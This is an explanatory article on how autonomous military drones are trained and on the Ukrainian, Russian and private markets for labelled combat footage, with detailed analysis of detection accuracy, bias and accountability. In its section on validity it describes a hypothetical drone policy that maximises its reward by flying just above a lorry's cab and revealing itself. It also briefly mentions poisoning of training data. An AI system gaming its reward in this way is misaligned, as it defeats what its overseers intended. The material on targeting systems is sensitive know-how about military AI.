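# How autonomous military vehicles and weapons are trained: operational records, reinforcement learning and human feedback

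## The three sources of training and what each can teach

Autonomous military vehicles and weapons are drones, ground robots, boats and aircraft whose software carries out part of a mission without moment-to-moment human control. Programmers once wrote nearly all of that software as explicit rules. They now use machine learning for a growing share of it, setting up a model with many adjustable values and letting a training procedure find those values. The training draws on labelled records of past operations, trial and error in simulation, and human demonstrations or judgement.

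Learned software usually runs only parts of these machines. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, compared with nearly 2 million drones built that year, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) found no drone in service that could take a goal and work out everything else alone. It describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine and places Russia's V2U drone closest to full autonomy. But it also says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, so even specialists do not define full autonomy consistently.

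### The layers of an autonomous system

In a hypothetical case, a small, unarmed patrol drone has to find a particular lorry on a country road and keep it in view. An operator watches the video and decides what, if anything, to do next.

The perception layer turns camera images into named objects with positions, such as the lorry. Navigation and flight control keep the drone in the air and steer it where it should go. Tactics is the choice of what to do next, such as how far behind the lorry to stay, when to climb, and what to do when the road runs under trees. The decision to use force sits above these layers and, in this example, belongs entirely to the operator.

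Engineers almost always use learning for perception, because rules that recognise a lorry from any angle and in any light are extremely hard to write. They more often use conventional code for flight control. The Ukrainian ZIR kit, a module that fits many kinds of drone, pairs a trained recognition model with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that handles waypoints and navigation. In the Ukrainian systems that CSIS examined, people still decide whether to engage.

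Tactics can be written by hand as rules or learned by a machine. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the older, hand-written method: developers interview pilots, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and program that model as a script of rules. The work is slow, and knowledge is lost between the steps. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights in training, can capture richer patterns, but the reasons for its actions stay implicit. Three-quarters of the 24 groups of studies in the survey used a neural network.

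Many designers combine hand-written rules with learned components. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) put a learned component into a single node of a hand-written behaviour tree, a branching script of conditions and actions. Hand-written rules still governed collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base, and the whole system remained open to inspection.

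The US Air Force has built a similar division into its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters meant to fly beside crewed ones. The service's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes mission software from RTX Collins on a General Atomics aircraft and from Shield AI on an Anduril one. The architecture separates mission software from safety-critical flight systems, so the service can update the mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to ExecutiveGov. The aircraft maker is responsible for integrating mission autonomy with flight autonomy, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. With this division, a bad manoeuvre could originate with the software company, with the aircraft maker, or in the integration of their products.

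### Learning from labelled records

Operational data are recordings made during real missions, such as drone video, flight logs and operators' reports. A label is a description attached to a recording, usually by a person, such as "lorry, partly hidden". During training, the model predicts a label for each image. The training program compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the model's numerical values slightly to bring the next prediction closer. After enough repetitions, the model reproduces the labels, and it will also label new images correctly as long as they resemble the training images.

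This source can teach the patrol drone to recognise a lorry. It teaches very little about pursuit, since a labelled frame shows where the lorry was but not what the drone should have done next. The model also learns the labellers' mistakes. If they marked every green lorry as military, the model will do the same.

The condition that new images resemble old ones is hard to meet in war. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. Ukrainian volunteers encountered one in 2022. They had trained their first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, and the models became less useful when the fighting moved and the footage began to come from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. Opponents also cause such shifts deliberately, with camouflage, decoys and new equipment. CSIS found that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian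 network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone for its model to recognise it.

Suitable combat data are hard to get. Machines need a lot of experience to learn from, which Dantas and colleagues describe as scarce and costly to gather on real aircraft and, in defence, often classified. In *Bytes and Battles*, a study of data governance in military AI, Afina and Grand-Clément also identify the problems of harmful bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The data are also one-sided. Ukrainian analysts labelled Russian equipment because they needed to find it, so a model trained on their work gets fewer examples of whatever they had no reason to mark.

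Ukraine has less trouble with the quantity of data, since its Delta battlefield system takes in tens of terabytes a day. But recordings contain only what happened. They cannot show what the lorry would have done if the drone had climbed instead of turning, and a machine that chooses actions has to learn from the consequences of its own choices. Developers turn to simulation for this reason, as well as for cost and secrecy.

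### Learning from reward in simulation

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into its next action. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, aiming to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A simulator presents a situation, the policy picks an action, the simulator works out the result, and a formula called the reward function scores that result. After many steps, the training program adjusts the policy so that actions with high scores become more likely. The machine therefore learns to pursue whatever the reward function scores highly, even if that isn't what the designer intended.

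The patrol drone might earn points for every moment the lorry stays near the centre of the picture and lose points for flying too close. In a simulator it can crash ten thousand times and use up nothing but computing time. It learns to follow well, but there is no assurance that simulated lorries, trees and gusts behave like real ones.

*Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025) describes a close real counterpart. The researchers trained a perception model on images from the internet and on others that they collected and labelled by hand. They then trained a separate tracking policy by reward in a savannah setting in AirSim, Microsoft's drone simulator. The target was another drone that wove from side to side or up and down, with random width and rhythm. The system therefore learned recognition from labelled images and pursuit from reward. *StableTracker*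 (2025) simplified the problem further by giving the policy the target's true position in training, which removed the need for recognition. The trained drone did follow another drone in real flight. This is good evidence that the policy can track a target, but it doesn't show whether the drone could tell one vehicle from another.

Reinforcement learning requires rewards frequent enough to learn from. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tried to teach a simulated drone to land on a platform on top of a ground vehicle, with a reward only for success. When the policy controlled two of the four commands and the drone descended at a steady preset speed, it landed every time after about 500 trials. When the policy also controlled the throttle, it succeeded less than 5 percent of the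 time after 1,000 trials. With all four commands, it failed to learn the task. A policy that starts out acting at random almost never lands, so it almost never receives the reward.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, often on expert advice, so that learning does not depend on rare final success. A drone learning to land, for example, might receive a reward for each metre it gets closer to the landing point. Each added reward also increases the risk of reinforcing the wrong behaviour.

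A policy that works in simulation usually does worse on a real machine in real conditions. This loss is called the simulation-to-reality gap. One response is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's physics and scenarios during training so that those conditions fall somewhere within the range. *AirGym* (2025) reports outdoor flights in a moderate breeze, where training with random pushes and timing offsets raised the share of successful runs from 0.3 to 0.6 at 1.6 metres per second, and from 0.2 to 0.5 at 2.5 metres per second. These are large gains, but four or five runs in ten still failed.

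Variety that the developers did not think to include in training can matter a great deal. In another part of the same work, policies trained only with balls succeeded 72.9 percent of the time with cubes, while policies trained only with cubes succeeded 25 percent of the time with balls. That difference would have been hard to predict.

Engineers can also add a safety filter, separate software that overrides any command from the policy that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude. This can keep the patrol drone out of the trees, but it cannot make the drone follow the right lorry.

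### Learning from people

People can supply information missing from both operational records and reward functions. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) sorts human contributions by who is in control during learning.

| Human contribution | Who controls the machine | What the training receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | A full record of situations and the person's actions | Needs many examples from someone who can do the task |
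| Correction during a trial | Both, in turn | The person's actions at the moments when the policy went wrong | Needs constant watching |
| Judgement | The machine | Marks or rankings of what the machine did | The person's standard may drift |

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The designer does not have to write a reward function, but small copying errors can lead the machine into situations the expert never demonstrated. Corrections address that weakness because they come from those situations.

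Goecks and colleagues measured the difference on their landing task. Four participants each trained policies using demonstration alone, correction alone, and demonstration followed by correction, with the same number of practice runs for each method. After 20 runs, demonstration alone produced successful landings in 76 percent of tests. The combination reached 90 percent and used about 38 percent less human data. Correction alone did worst, since a policy that starts out acting randomly does little worth correcting. Goecks and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of data each method yields: good pilots fly stable paths, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. The sample was small, with only four people in a simulator, but the explanation is plausible and does not depend on the exact percentages.

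A person who judges a machine's behaviour needs to understand the goal but does not need to be able to fly. The trainer can mark actions as good or bad while the machine performs, or compare recorded clips afterwards. Preference learning infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on that function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Its early uses were often in control tasks, before chatbots made it famous.

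Human judgement has drawbacks too. A machine may act faster than a person can react, which makes it unclear which action the person was grading. Waytowich and colleagues also note that people grade against their current expectations, so an action that pleased them early in training may disappoint them later.

An experienced pilot could give the patrol drone all three kinds of help. The pilot first flies behind a lorry to show a sensible distance, then takes over whenever the policy loses the lorry under trees. Afterwards, the pilot compares pairs of clips and picks the ones where the drone hung back and attracted no attention. It would be hard to write a formula for attracting no attention. However, the training then reflects one pilot's habits and taste, formed on the roads that pilot happened to fly over, and another pilot might have chosen differently.

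### Feedback in training and supervision in use

Human supervision of a system in use affects the current mission but, unlike human feedback in training, does not change the policy unless someone later trains on the record. The two are easy to confuse because the person's action can be the same. In the landing experiment, a participant who held down the joystick trigger took control of the drone and also added new training data. An operator who overrides a fielded drone might take control without adding training data.

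American policy deals with supervision in use through its definitions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of system:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets the operator step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
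- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, even where software finds them, ranks them or guides the final approach.

None of these categories depends on how the software learned. A policy can fly alone or under close supervision, whether it was trained purely by reward or with thousands of human judgements.

Supervision also depends on a working radio link. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, the pilot confirms a target and locks on, and the drone flies the last stretch itself. The pilot can make small adjustments if the link survives, CSIS reports. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues on its own, and people influence it only through its software and the target chosen beforehand.

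### Reliability, validity and accountability

Reliability is how far people can count on the machine to perform in actual use as it did in training and testing. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout their lives. However, Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in some ways that nobody can anticipate. For example, a hundred good flights over dry roads are only weak evidence that the patrol drone will perform well over snow.

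Training is valid if it measures the right thing. Suppose the drone learns to keep the lorry perfectly centred by flying just above the cab, at the closest distance the reward function allows. It would get the maximum score but reveal its presence. Repeating the test would not expose the fault, because the drone would do the same thing every time. Someone has to ask whether a centred picture is a good measure of a patrol. Labels and human preferences need the same check, because they are proxies for what people want and may not match it.

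Accountability means who must answer for the behaviour. The patrol drone's behaviour reflects choices by the people who labelled its images, the engineer who wrote its reward function, the pilot who corrected it, the testers who passed it and the commander who sent it out. The American directive requires methods, data sources and design records that relevant staff can audit. Without those, an investigator could hardly tell which of these people's choices mattered. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads at every level responsible for ensuring that military and intelligence uses of AI respect civil liberties and privacy law. It also ordered an update of the weapons directive within 90 days. Such rules settle who answers for sending the drone, but are less clear about who answers for a reward function that the commander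 has never seen.

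## Avengers Labs: training recognition on labelled combat footage from Ukraine

Avengers Labs is a platform on which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lets approved companies train AI models on labelled footage from the war. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies created the platform and also built DELTA, the battle-management system that supplies most of the footage. In August 2026 the collection held 5 million annotated frames, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including reconnaissance drones and Shahed attack drones. The ministry says a private company would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of this scale and quality, which is probably right, since no company flies its own missions over a front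 line.

### From drone video to labelled frame

DELTA gives units a live map of friendly and enemy positions. Its streaming module, VEZHA, carries video from drones and fixed cameras. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the sources as thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. Crews stream the video because someone needs to see it during the fighting, and it becomes training material later.

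Before a model can learn from the video, someone has to select still frames and label what is in them, usually by drawing a rectangle around each object and giving it a class name such as "tank". Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, calls the Avengers collection the world's largest manually labelled dataset of enemy military hardware. During training, everything outside the labelled rectangles counts as background, so if a labeller overlooks a vehicle, the model learns to ignore similar ones. The trained model draws its own rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score.

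The variety of the collection depends more on the number of flights than on the number of frames, because frames from one flight tend to show the same few vehicles in the same light. The ministry's March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, described millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. That is far more flying than the 56 hours of video that 5 million consecutive frames would roughly fill at 25 frames a second. If the number of flights still holds for the 5 million, an average flight contributed between 50 and 500 frames.

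### Training inside the ministry's perimeter

Resolution No. 310, which Ukraine's government adopted on 12 March 2026, lets companies train models on this material without taking it away. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, explains that participants may use the ministry's software to train, configure, test and assess models, but may not extract, copy or transfer the contents of its databases. In effect, a company brings its model to the data and gets back a version trained on the footage.

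The ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. A recent image of a Russian position could reveal where a Ukrainian crew flies and what its commanders know.

These protections are sensible, but they have drawbacks for training. Longer delays mean that models learn from older equipment and camouflage. If anonymisation removes places and dates, developers cannot easily check whether a model trained on one region or season works in another. A company without direct access to the database also has fewer chances to notice incorrect labels.

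To join, a Ukrainian company must have no Russian ties among its owners or managers, no business in Russia and no sanctions against it, and it must not operate in the occupied territories. The ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days. The access agreement must then cover matters such as confidentiality, subcontractors, how the ministry monitors compliance and who is liable for breaches. The terms that Asters lists all concern use of the data and set no standard for the resulting model, so responsibility for testing it must be assigned elsewhere, such as in the contract under which an army buys it.

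More than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform by September 2026, and three products tested on it were in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*. A sister platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir and began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry later counted *Over 100 Ukrainian companies* training models there.

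### The British agreement

Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government announced that Britain would be the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs. In return, Ukraine would be able to draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

On 25 September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to 12 companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone reports that the British ministry is especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. The Ukrainian ministry confirmed the 12-company limit that day and ruled out downloading or transferring the data. Companies therefore get access through governments, unlike buyers of privately sold combat footage.

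Britain's claim to be first needs some qualification. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that a similar partnership with Germany, announced in April, promised data from DELTA and other systems. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the machine-learning platform itself.

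Britain may also use the data to choose targets. A defence source told the military publication Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026).

### What the 70 percent figure measures

The Ukrainian ministry reports that a detection system trained on the dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It says the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time and helps identify them by day and night.

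The first number, more than 3,000 streams a day, measures workload, and watching that many would take a very large staff. The ministry made the same case in an earlier statement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, which said that automatic analysis reduces errors caused by tired operators. But a count of streams or detections does not show how many detections were correct.

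The 70 percent figure appears to be recall, the share of real targets that a detector finds. Judging a detector also requires its precision, the share of its alarms that are real targets. A detector that marked every object in view would have perfect recall but very low precision. Developers balance the two by setting the confidence score at which the software raises an alarm. At a lower threshold, it finds more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. The ministry's figure describes performance at one unknown threshold, with no matching figure for false alarms.

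It is also unclear what the 70 percent is a share of, because the ministry has described it differently over time:

- In 2025, the ministry's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* put it at 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, with 2.2 seconds to detect a single unit.
- A later account, in Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*, has the defence minister of the time, Denys Shmyhal, claiming 70 percent accuracy in detecting "unique equipment units". Work on detection at night was still under way.
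- In August 2026 the ministry applied the figure to all enemy targets and said that the system worked at night as well.

It seems more likely that the ministry reused an old figure and described it more broadly, since a new measurement covering more kinds of target would probably have produced a different result. But the system may have improved enough to keep the same score on a harder task. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, still attributed both the 70 percent and 2.2-second figures to the ministry's 2025 statement.

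The phrase "unique equipment units" suggests that the ministry counts each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in. A detector can do well by that count and still miss the vehicle in most frames. If it recognises a certain tank in only 10 percent of frames, its chance of detecting the tank at least once in 20 independent frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The true gain is smaller because real frames are far from independent, since a tank under a net stays under the net. The repeated chances help an analyst who watches a stream for ten minutes, but not a drone that has to react within a second. False alarms also accumulate over repeated frames.

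The score also depends on who counted the real targets. If people counted them by watching the same video, they left out every vehicle they could not see. For example, if the footage contains 1,000 vehicles and the labellers found 800, a detector that finds 560 of those 800 scores 70 percent. If it finds none of the other 200, its true recall is 56 percent. If it finds some of them, the test wrongly counts them as false alarms.

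### A worked example of false alarms

The missing false-alarm rate matters most where targets are rare. The following numbers are invented and do not describe Avengers or any other real system.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 targets and 19,900 other objects, such as cars, sheds, farm machines and wrecks. If the detector catches 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else, it raises 95 correct alarms and 398 false ones. Only 95 of the 493 alarms, about 19 percent, are right.

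In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the share of targets caught and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The share *b* is called the base rate. The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the base rate.

| Targets among 20,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
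|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 2) | 9,500 | 200 | 98% |
| 1,000 (1 in 20) | 950 | 380 | 71% |
| 100 (1 in 200) | 95 | 398 | 19% |

Better recall barely helps in the last row. Even if the detector caught all 100 targets, only 20 percent of its alarms would be correct. To raise that to 90 percent, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.05 percent of other objects, or roughly 1 in 1,900, instead of 2 percent.

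The base rate depends on how people use the machine. The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on its data. In one, an operator picks out a target and the drone adjusts its own path in the final stage. The operator has already ruled out nearly everything else in the landscape, so the software mainly has to track one object. In the other, the machine enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts on its "mission logic". Every car and shed in the area is a possible false alarm. The same detector could perform well in the first use and be wrong most of the time in the second.

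A human reviewer can reject many of the false alarms, especially with a closer view or a second sensor. Review helps less when the reviewer sees the same blurred picture that triggered the false alarm. Reviewers may also grow careless after dismissing four out of every five alarms.

### What the footage can teach a machine to do

The Avengers data mainly train perception. Antoniuk says they are used to teach models to recognise and classify battlefield objects. Reuters, in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), gives a slightly wider account that includes the behaviour of people and machines. For example, a model might learn from video how a column of vehicles usually moves and predict where it will be a few seconds later. That would help a drone follow the column but would not teach it to fly.

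Labelled frames leave out the pilot's actions, so what a recording can teach depends on what else developers keep with the video:

| Contents of the recording | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Single frames with labelled objects | To recognise those objects |
| Video in which labels follow each object over time | To keep track of an object and predict its movement |
| Video with the pilot's commands and the drone's speed, height and attitude | To copy the pilot, by behaviour cloning |
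| The same, with the purpose and result of every mission, including failures | To estimate which choices led to success |

The log would also need to pair each command with the frame the pilot was reacting to, allowing for the video's delay over the radio link. Otherwise the policy learns to react to the wrong situation. The records would need to include the orders the pilot was given too, because turning away from a vehicle is a mistake on one mission and correct on another.

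DELTA or the drones may store some of this information, but the ministry describes the Avengers collection in terms of frames and objects. The "mission logic" in its second use must therefore come mostly from another source, such as hand-written rules or a policy trained in simulation. If a drone with an Avengers-trained model goes to the wrong place, an investigator has to establish whether the model misidentified an object or the separate logic produced the wrong response to a correctly identified one.

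### What the cameras did not record

Operators send drones where they expect to find the enemy, so the footage probably shows far more military equipment per frame than footage of the surrounding countryside would. A model trained and tested on such footage is exposed to few ordinary roads, farms and villages. Its measured false-alarm rate may therefore understate the rate on missions that search a wide area.

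Incentives can strengthen this effect. Euromaidan Press reports that DELTA's automatic reporting grew to include reconnaissance targets more than 20 kilometres from the line of contact, with extra incentives for reconnaissance units. These incentives are a reasonable way to obtain footage from places that drones rarely reach, but they reward crews for finding targets, and a detector also needs many pictures of harmless things in those same places. The ministry selects further when it adds new data that have "practical value in combat conditions", which footage of an empty road may not seem to have.

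Footage of successes is also more likely to be kept than footage of failures. A crew has good reason to save and share a clip of a hit, but little reason to keep footage of a flight that found nothing or lost its link halfway. No public figures show how strong this tendency is in DELTA. Live streaming should reduce it, because the video reaches the system before anyone knows how the mission will end, but it could return when people choose which video to label.

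Manually labelled footage marks only the camouflaged vehicles that a person managed to spot. The best-hidden vehicles go unlabelled and count as background wherever they appear in a frame, and adding more footage labelled the same way cannot fix this. Digital State claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but the system could score well on labelled vehicles and still score poorly on well-hidden ones.

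The detector may also influence its own future training. It already runs inside DELTA, where its alarms direct people's attention. If those people then label the clips it flagged, the next model will learn mostly from what the current model can find, and the kinds of vehicle it misses will stay rare in the data. The ministry could counter this by having people label a random sample of frames, whether or not the detector raised an alarm. That sample would also give an unbiased estimate of the false alarm rate and of how often vehicles appear in the footage.

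### Labels without a check on the ground

Labellers work from images, usually of places that friendly soldiers cannot soon visit to check what is there. If an image shows a convincing wooden tank, the labeller will probably label it "tank". A test that uses such labels will then count the model as correct when it mistakes a similar decoy for a real tank. A second labeller can catch careless mistakes, but a good decoy deceives both people. Infrared images can help because a recently driven tank is warmer than a wooden decoy, though a tank parked overnight may also be cold.

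Even a correct label leaves out facts that matter for the use of force, including whose vehicle it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so shape alone is often not enough to tell. Inside DELTA, the map of friendly positions can help, but a drone that has lost its link has only the image and whatever information it carried at take-off.

Another is whether the object still poses a threat. The ministry illustrated its March announcement with a picture of four destroyed vehicles in a snow-covered field, each with a green targeting marker on it. The picture may be only an illustration, but it shows the difficulty. A destroyed tank still looks like a tank, and a detector that marks it is working as trained, because a model cannot learn a distinction that its labels do not contain. The class "infantry" has the same limitation, with graver consequences, because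 a wounded or surrendering soldier may look much like any other from above.

### Accuracy when conditions change

A fair test of a detector uses footage that differs from its training data in the same ways that footage in real use will. If developers set aside random frames for the test, many will be near-copies of training frames taken seconds apart on the same flights, and the score will be too high. Holding back whole flights is better, and holding back a whole season, region or type of equipment is better still. The ministry gives a single figure of 70 percent with no such breakdown, so it doesn't show how much the model's accuracy falls on footage unlike its training data.

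The United States has released a few numbers of this kind, though they are now old. In 2021 Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One on an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. The developers had trained it on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. When they tested it on images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the experiment, said the software had assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. A filter that discards low-confidence alarms would not have caught these errors.

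Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, is the better-known case. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Snow could halve the system's accuracy even after years of development and with a large budget. It hides edges, alters contrast and covers the ground against which the model has learned to pick out vehicles. The accuracy figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how accurate Maven is today.

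Ukraine has an advantage here because its dataset grows continuously and covers winter as well as summer. Progress on night detection since Shmyhal's time also suggests that the ministry works on known gaps. New equipment remains a problem, as it does for Zvook's microphones, and outside companies also have to wait for the data to be released.

The conditions of training and use may differ most in Britain. One of the first pilot projects under the August agreement turns buried fibre-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor. The British government plans to use it at a defence site against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", and later perhaps at airports, prisons and railways. A model cannot learn to interpret cable signals directly from camera frames, so the project presumably relies on other Ukrainian recordings. People who walk past a British base also behave differently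 from soldiers near a trench, and so few of them are hostile that even a low false-positive rate would make most alarms wrong. The developers would need to measure that rate at British sites, because they could not infer it from Ukrainian results.

### Russia's platform

Russia announced a similar service in October 2026. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), an article by the state outlet Sputnik, relays the Russian Ministry of Defence's claim that developers of unmanned systems can use a repository of processed video from drones in combat. The ministry also claims that more than 40 organisations have joined and that cryptographic and authentication systems control their access.

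The two platforms look broadly similar, in that a defence ministry collects combat video in one place and gives selected developers access. The Russian ministry gave less detail about its data. It did not publish the number of frames, a list of object classes or a detection rate, or say whether developers can download the material. Its "processed" video may or may not be labelled. The Russian figure of 40 organisations is above the about 30 Ukrainian companies on Avengers Labs and well below the 100 on Brave1 Dataroom, but the number of users does not measure quality in either country.

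The sources of the video suggest one difference, since Sputnik lists first-person-view drones first. A pilot steers these through the drone's own camera, often straight into a target, so their footage would contain many close approaches to objects the pilot had already chosen and fewer of the long, wide views that a reconnaissance drone provides. A detector trained mostly on such clips could be good at tracking a target at short range but poor at finding one in a wide landscape. First-person footage would also be a natural starting point for copying how pilots fly if the archive included their control inputs, but the Russian ministry mentioned only video.

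## The trade in combat footage and who answers for it

Private companies also supply combat footage to AI developers. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine to its library of ready-made training data. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stressed that the footage was real rather than simulated, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Customers presumably receive the labelled video itself, whereas Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026) explains that the data on Avengers Labs never leave the platform.

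### An undisclosed source

Kant did not tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from, or which agencies and defence customers the company works with. Organisations other than the state could hold that much video. OCHI, a Ukrainian nonprofit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours by December 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Private military companies also collect and analyse surveillance data, as the London think tank RUSI describes in *From Drones to Data*. These examples do not connect OCHI or any contractor to the sale.

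DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that Palantir, whose software runs Brave1 Dataroom, also partners with Enabled Intelligence on data labelling. In his essay *Battlefield Data for AI*, Manuel Herranz found no public evidence that the footage came through Brave1 or that Palantir owns it. Herranz runs Pangeanic, which sells training data and might gain from stricter sourcing rules, but he separates confirmed facts from guesses in the essay.

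The labels cover aerial objects, classes of vehicle and activity on the ground. Labelling is Enabled Intelligence's main business, so its own staff probably did some of the work, but they can hardly have labelled everything by hand. At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours contain 45 billion frames, or 9,000 times as many as the Avengers collection. Labelling just one frame per second, at ten seconds a frame, would take 2,500 people a year. Either people labelled a small selection or software labelled most of the footage. Software is much cheaper, but every model trained on its labels learns to miss the same things it misses.

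Kant said that the collection was available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. It is unclear who approves them. According to Zavadska (2026), in *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset*, Kant's list of military uses includes intelligence gathering, offensive and defensive operations, and carrying supplies into dangerous areas, and the company's announcement also mentioned target recognition. Kant also expects civilian uses in parcel delivery and remote sensing. Kertai (2026), in *Automating Drones*, recommended the dataset to developers of drones for "complex environments" and described its origin only as real Ukrainian drone footage.

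Enabled Intelligence's practices matter beyond this product. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, gave the company a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. DefenseScoop describes that work as foundational to the agency's part of Maven.

### A market without a regulator

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review published Cory Alpert's investigation of the wider market, *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace*. The Japanese edition, *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, describes the data as a source of funds for a country at war and says that no authority regulates the market yet. It reports that more than 100 companies and the British government already have access to the data.

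That count matches the Ukrainian ministry's figure for Brave1 Dataroom, so it probably measures access granted by the state. The size and prices of the private trade are harder to establish. Herranz writes that buyers apparently have to ask Enabled Intelligence for a quote. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* also notes that public releases about the Dataroom do not specify data rights or commercial terms.

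Ownership is unsettled too. In the newsletter *The Combat Data Market*, the commentator ghostfleet asks who owns footage collected by military units, private firms, volunteers or partner states, and who may export it. For example, a crew's video might pass through a volunteer group's server before a company copies it. Unless ownership is settled, a buyer cannot tell whether the seller had the right to sell the footage.

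Herranz describes a patchwork of export controls, data protection law, procurement rules and the law of war, so "Wild West" overstates the case a little, but no single set of rules covers a recording from collection to its last use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but applies if someone uses the same system for policing or a civilian purpose. For high-risk civilian systems, the act requires developers to keep track of where the training data came from and why any personal data in it was first collected. A developer who bought footage from an undisclosed source would struggle to comply.

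### From the camera to the trained model

Suppose a Ukrainian drone with an infrared camera films a tractor pulling a long trailer along a farm road at night, and a labeller marks it as a self-propelled gun. Two years later, a drone in another country flags a tractor as a gun, and investigators try to find out why. They would need records from every stage between the two events.

| Stage | What happens | What someone must keep |
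|---|---|---|
| Recording | A crew films the road | The untouched file, with date, time, place, camera, unit and the authority for the flight |
| Transfer | An archive passes the video to a seller | Every holder, the date of each transfer and the terms of use |
| Editing | The seller cuts clips, compresses them, and blurs or removes details | Each edit, and a link back to the untouched file |
| Labelling | A person or program marks the tractor as a gun | Who or what chose the label, when, how confidently, and whether anyone checked or disputed it |
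| Training | A developer trains a model | The versions of the dataset and the model, and the training settings |
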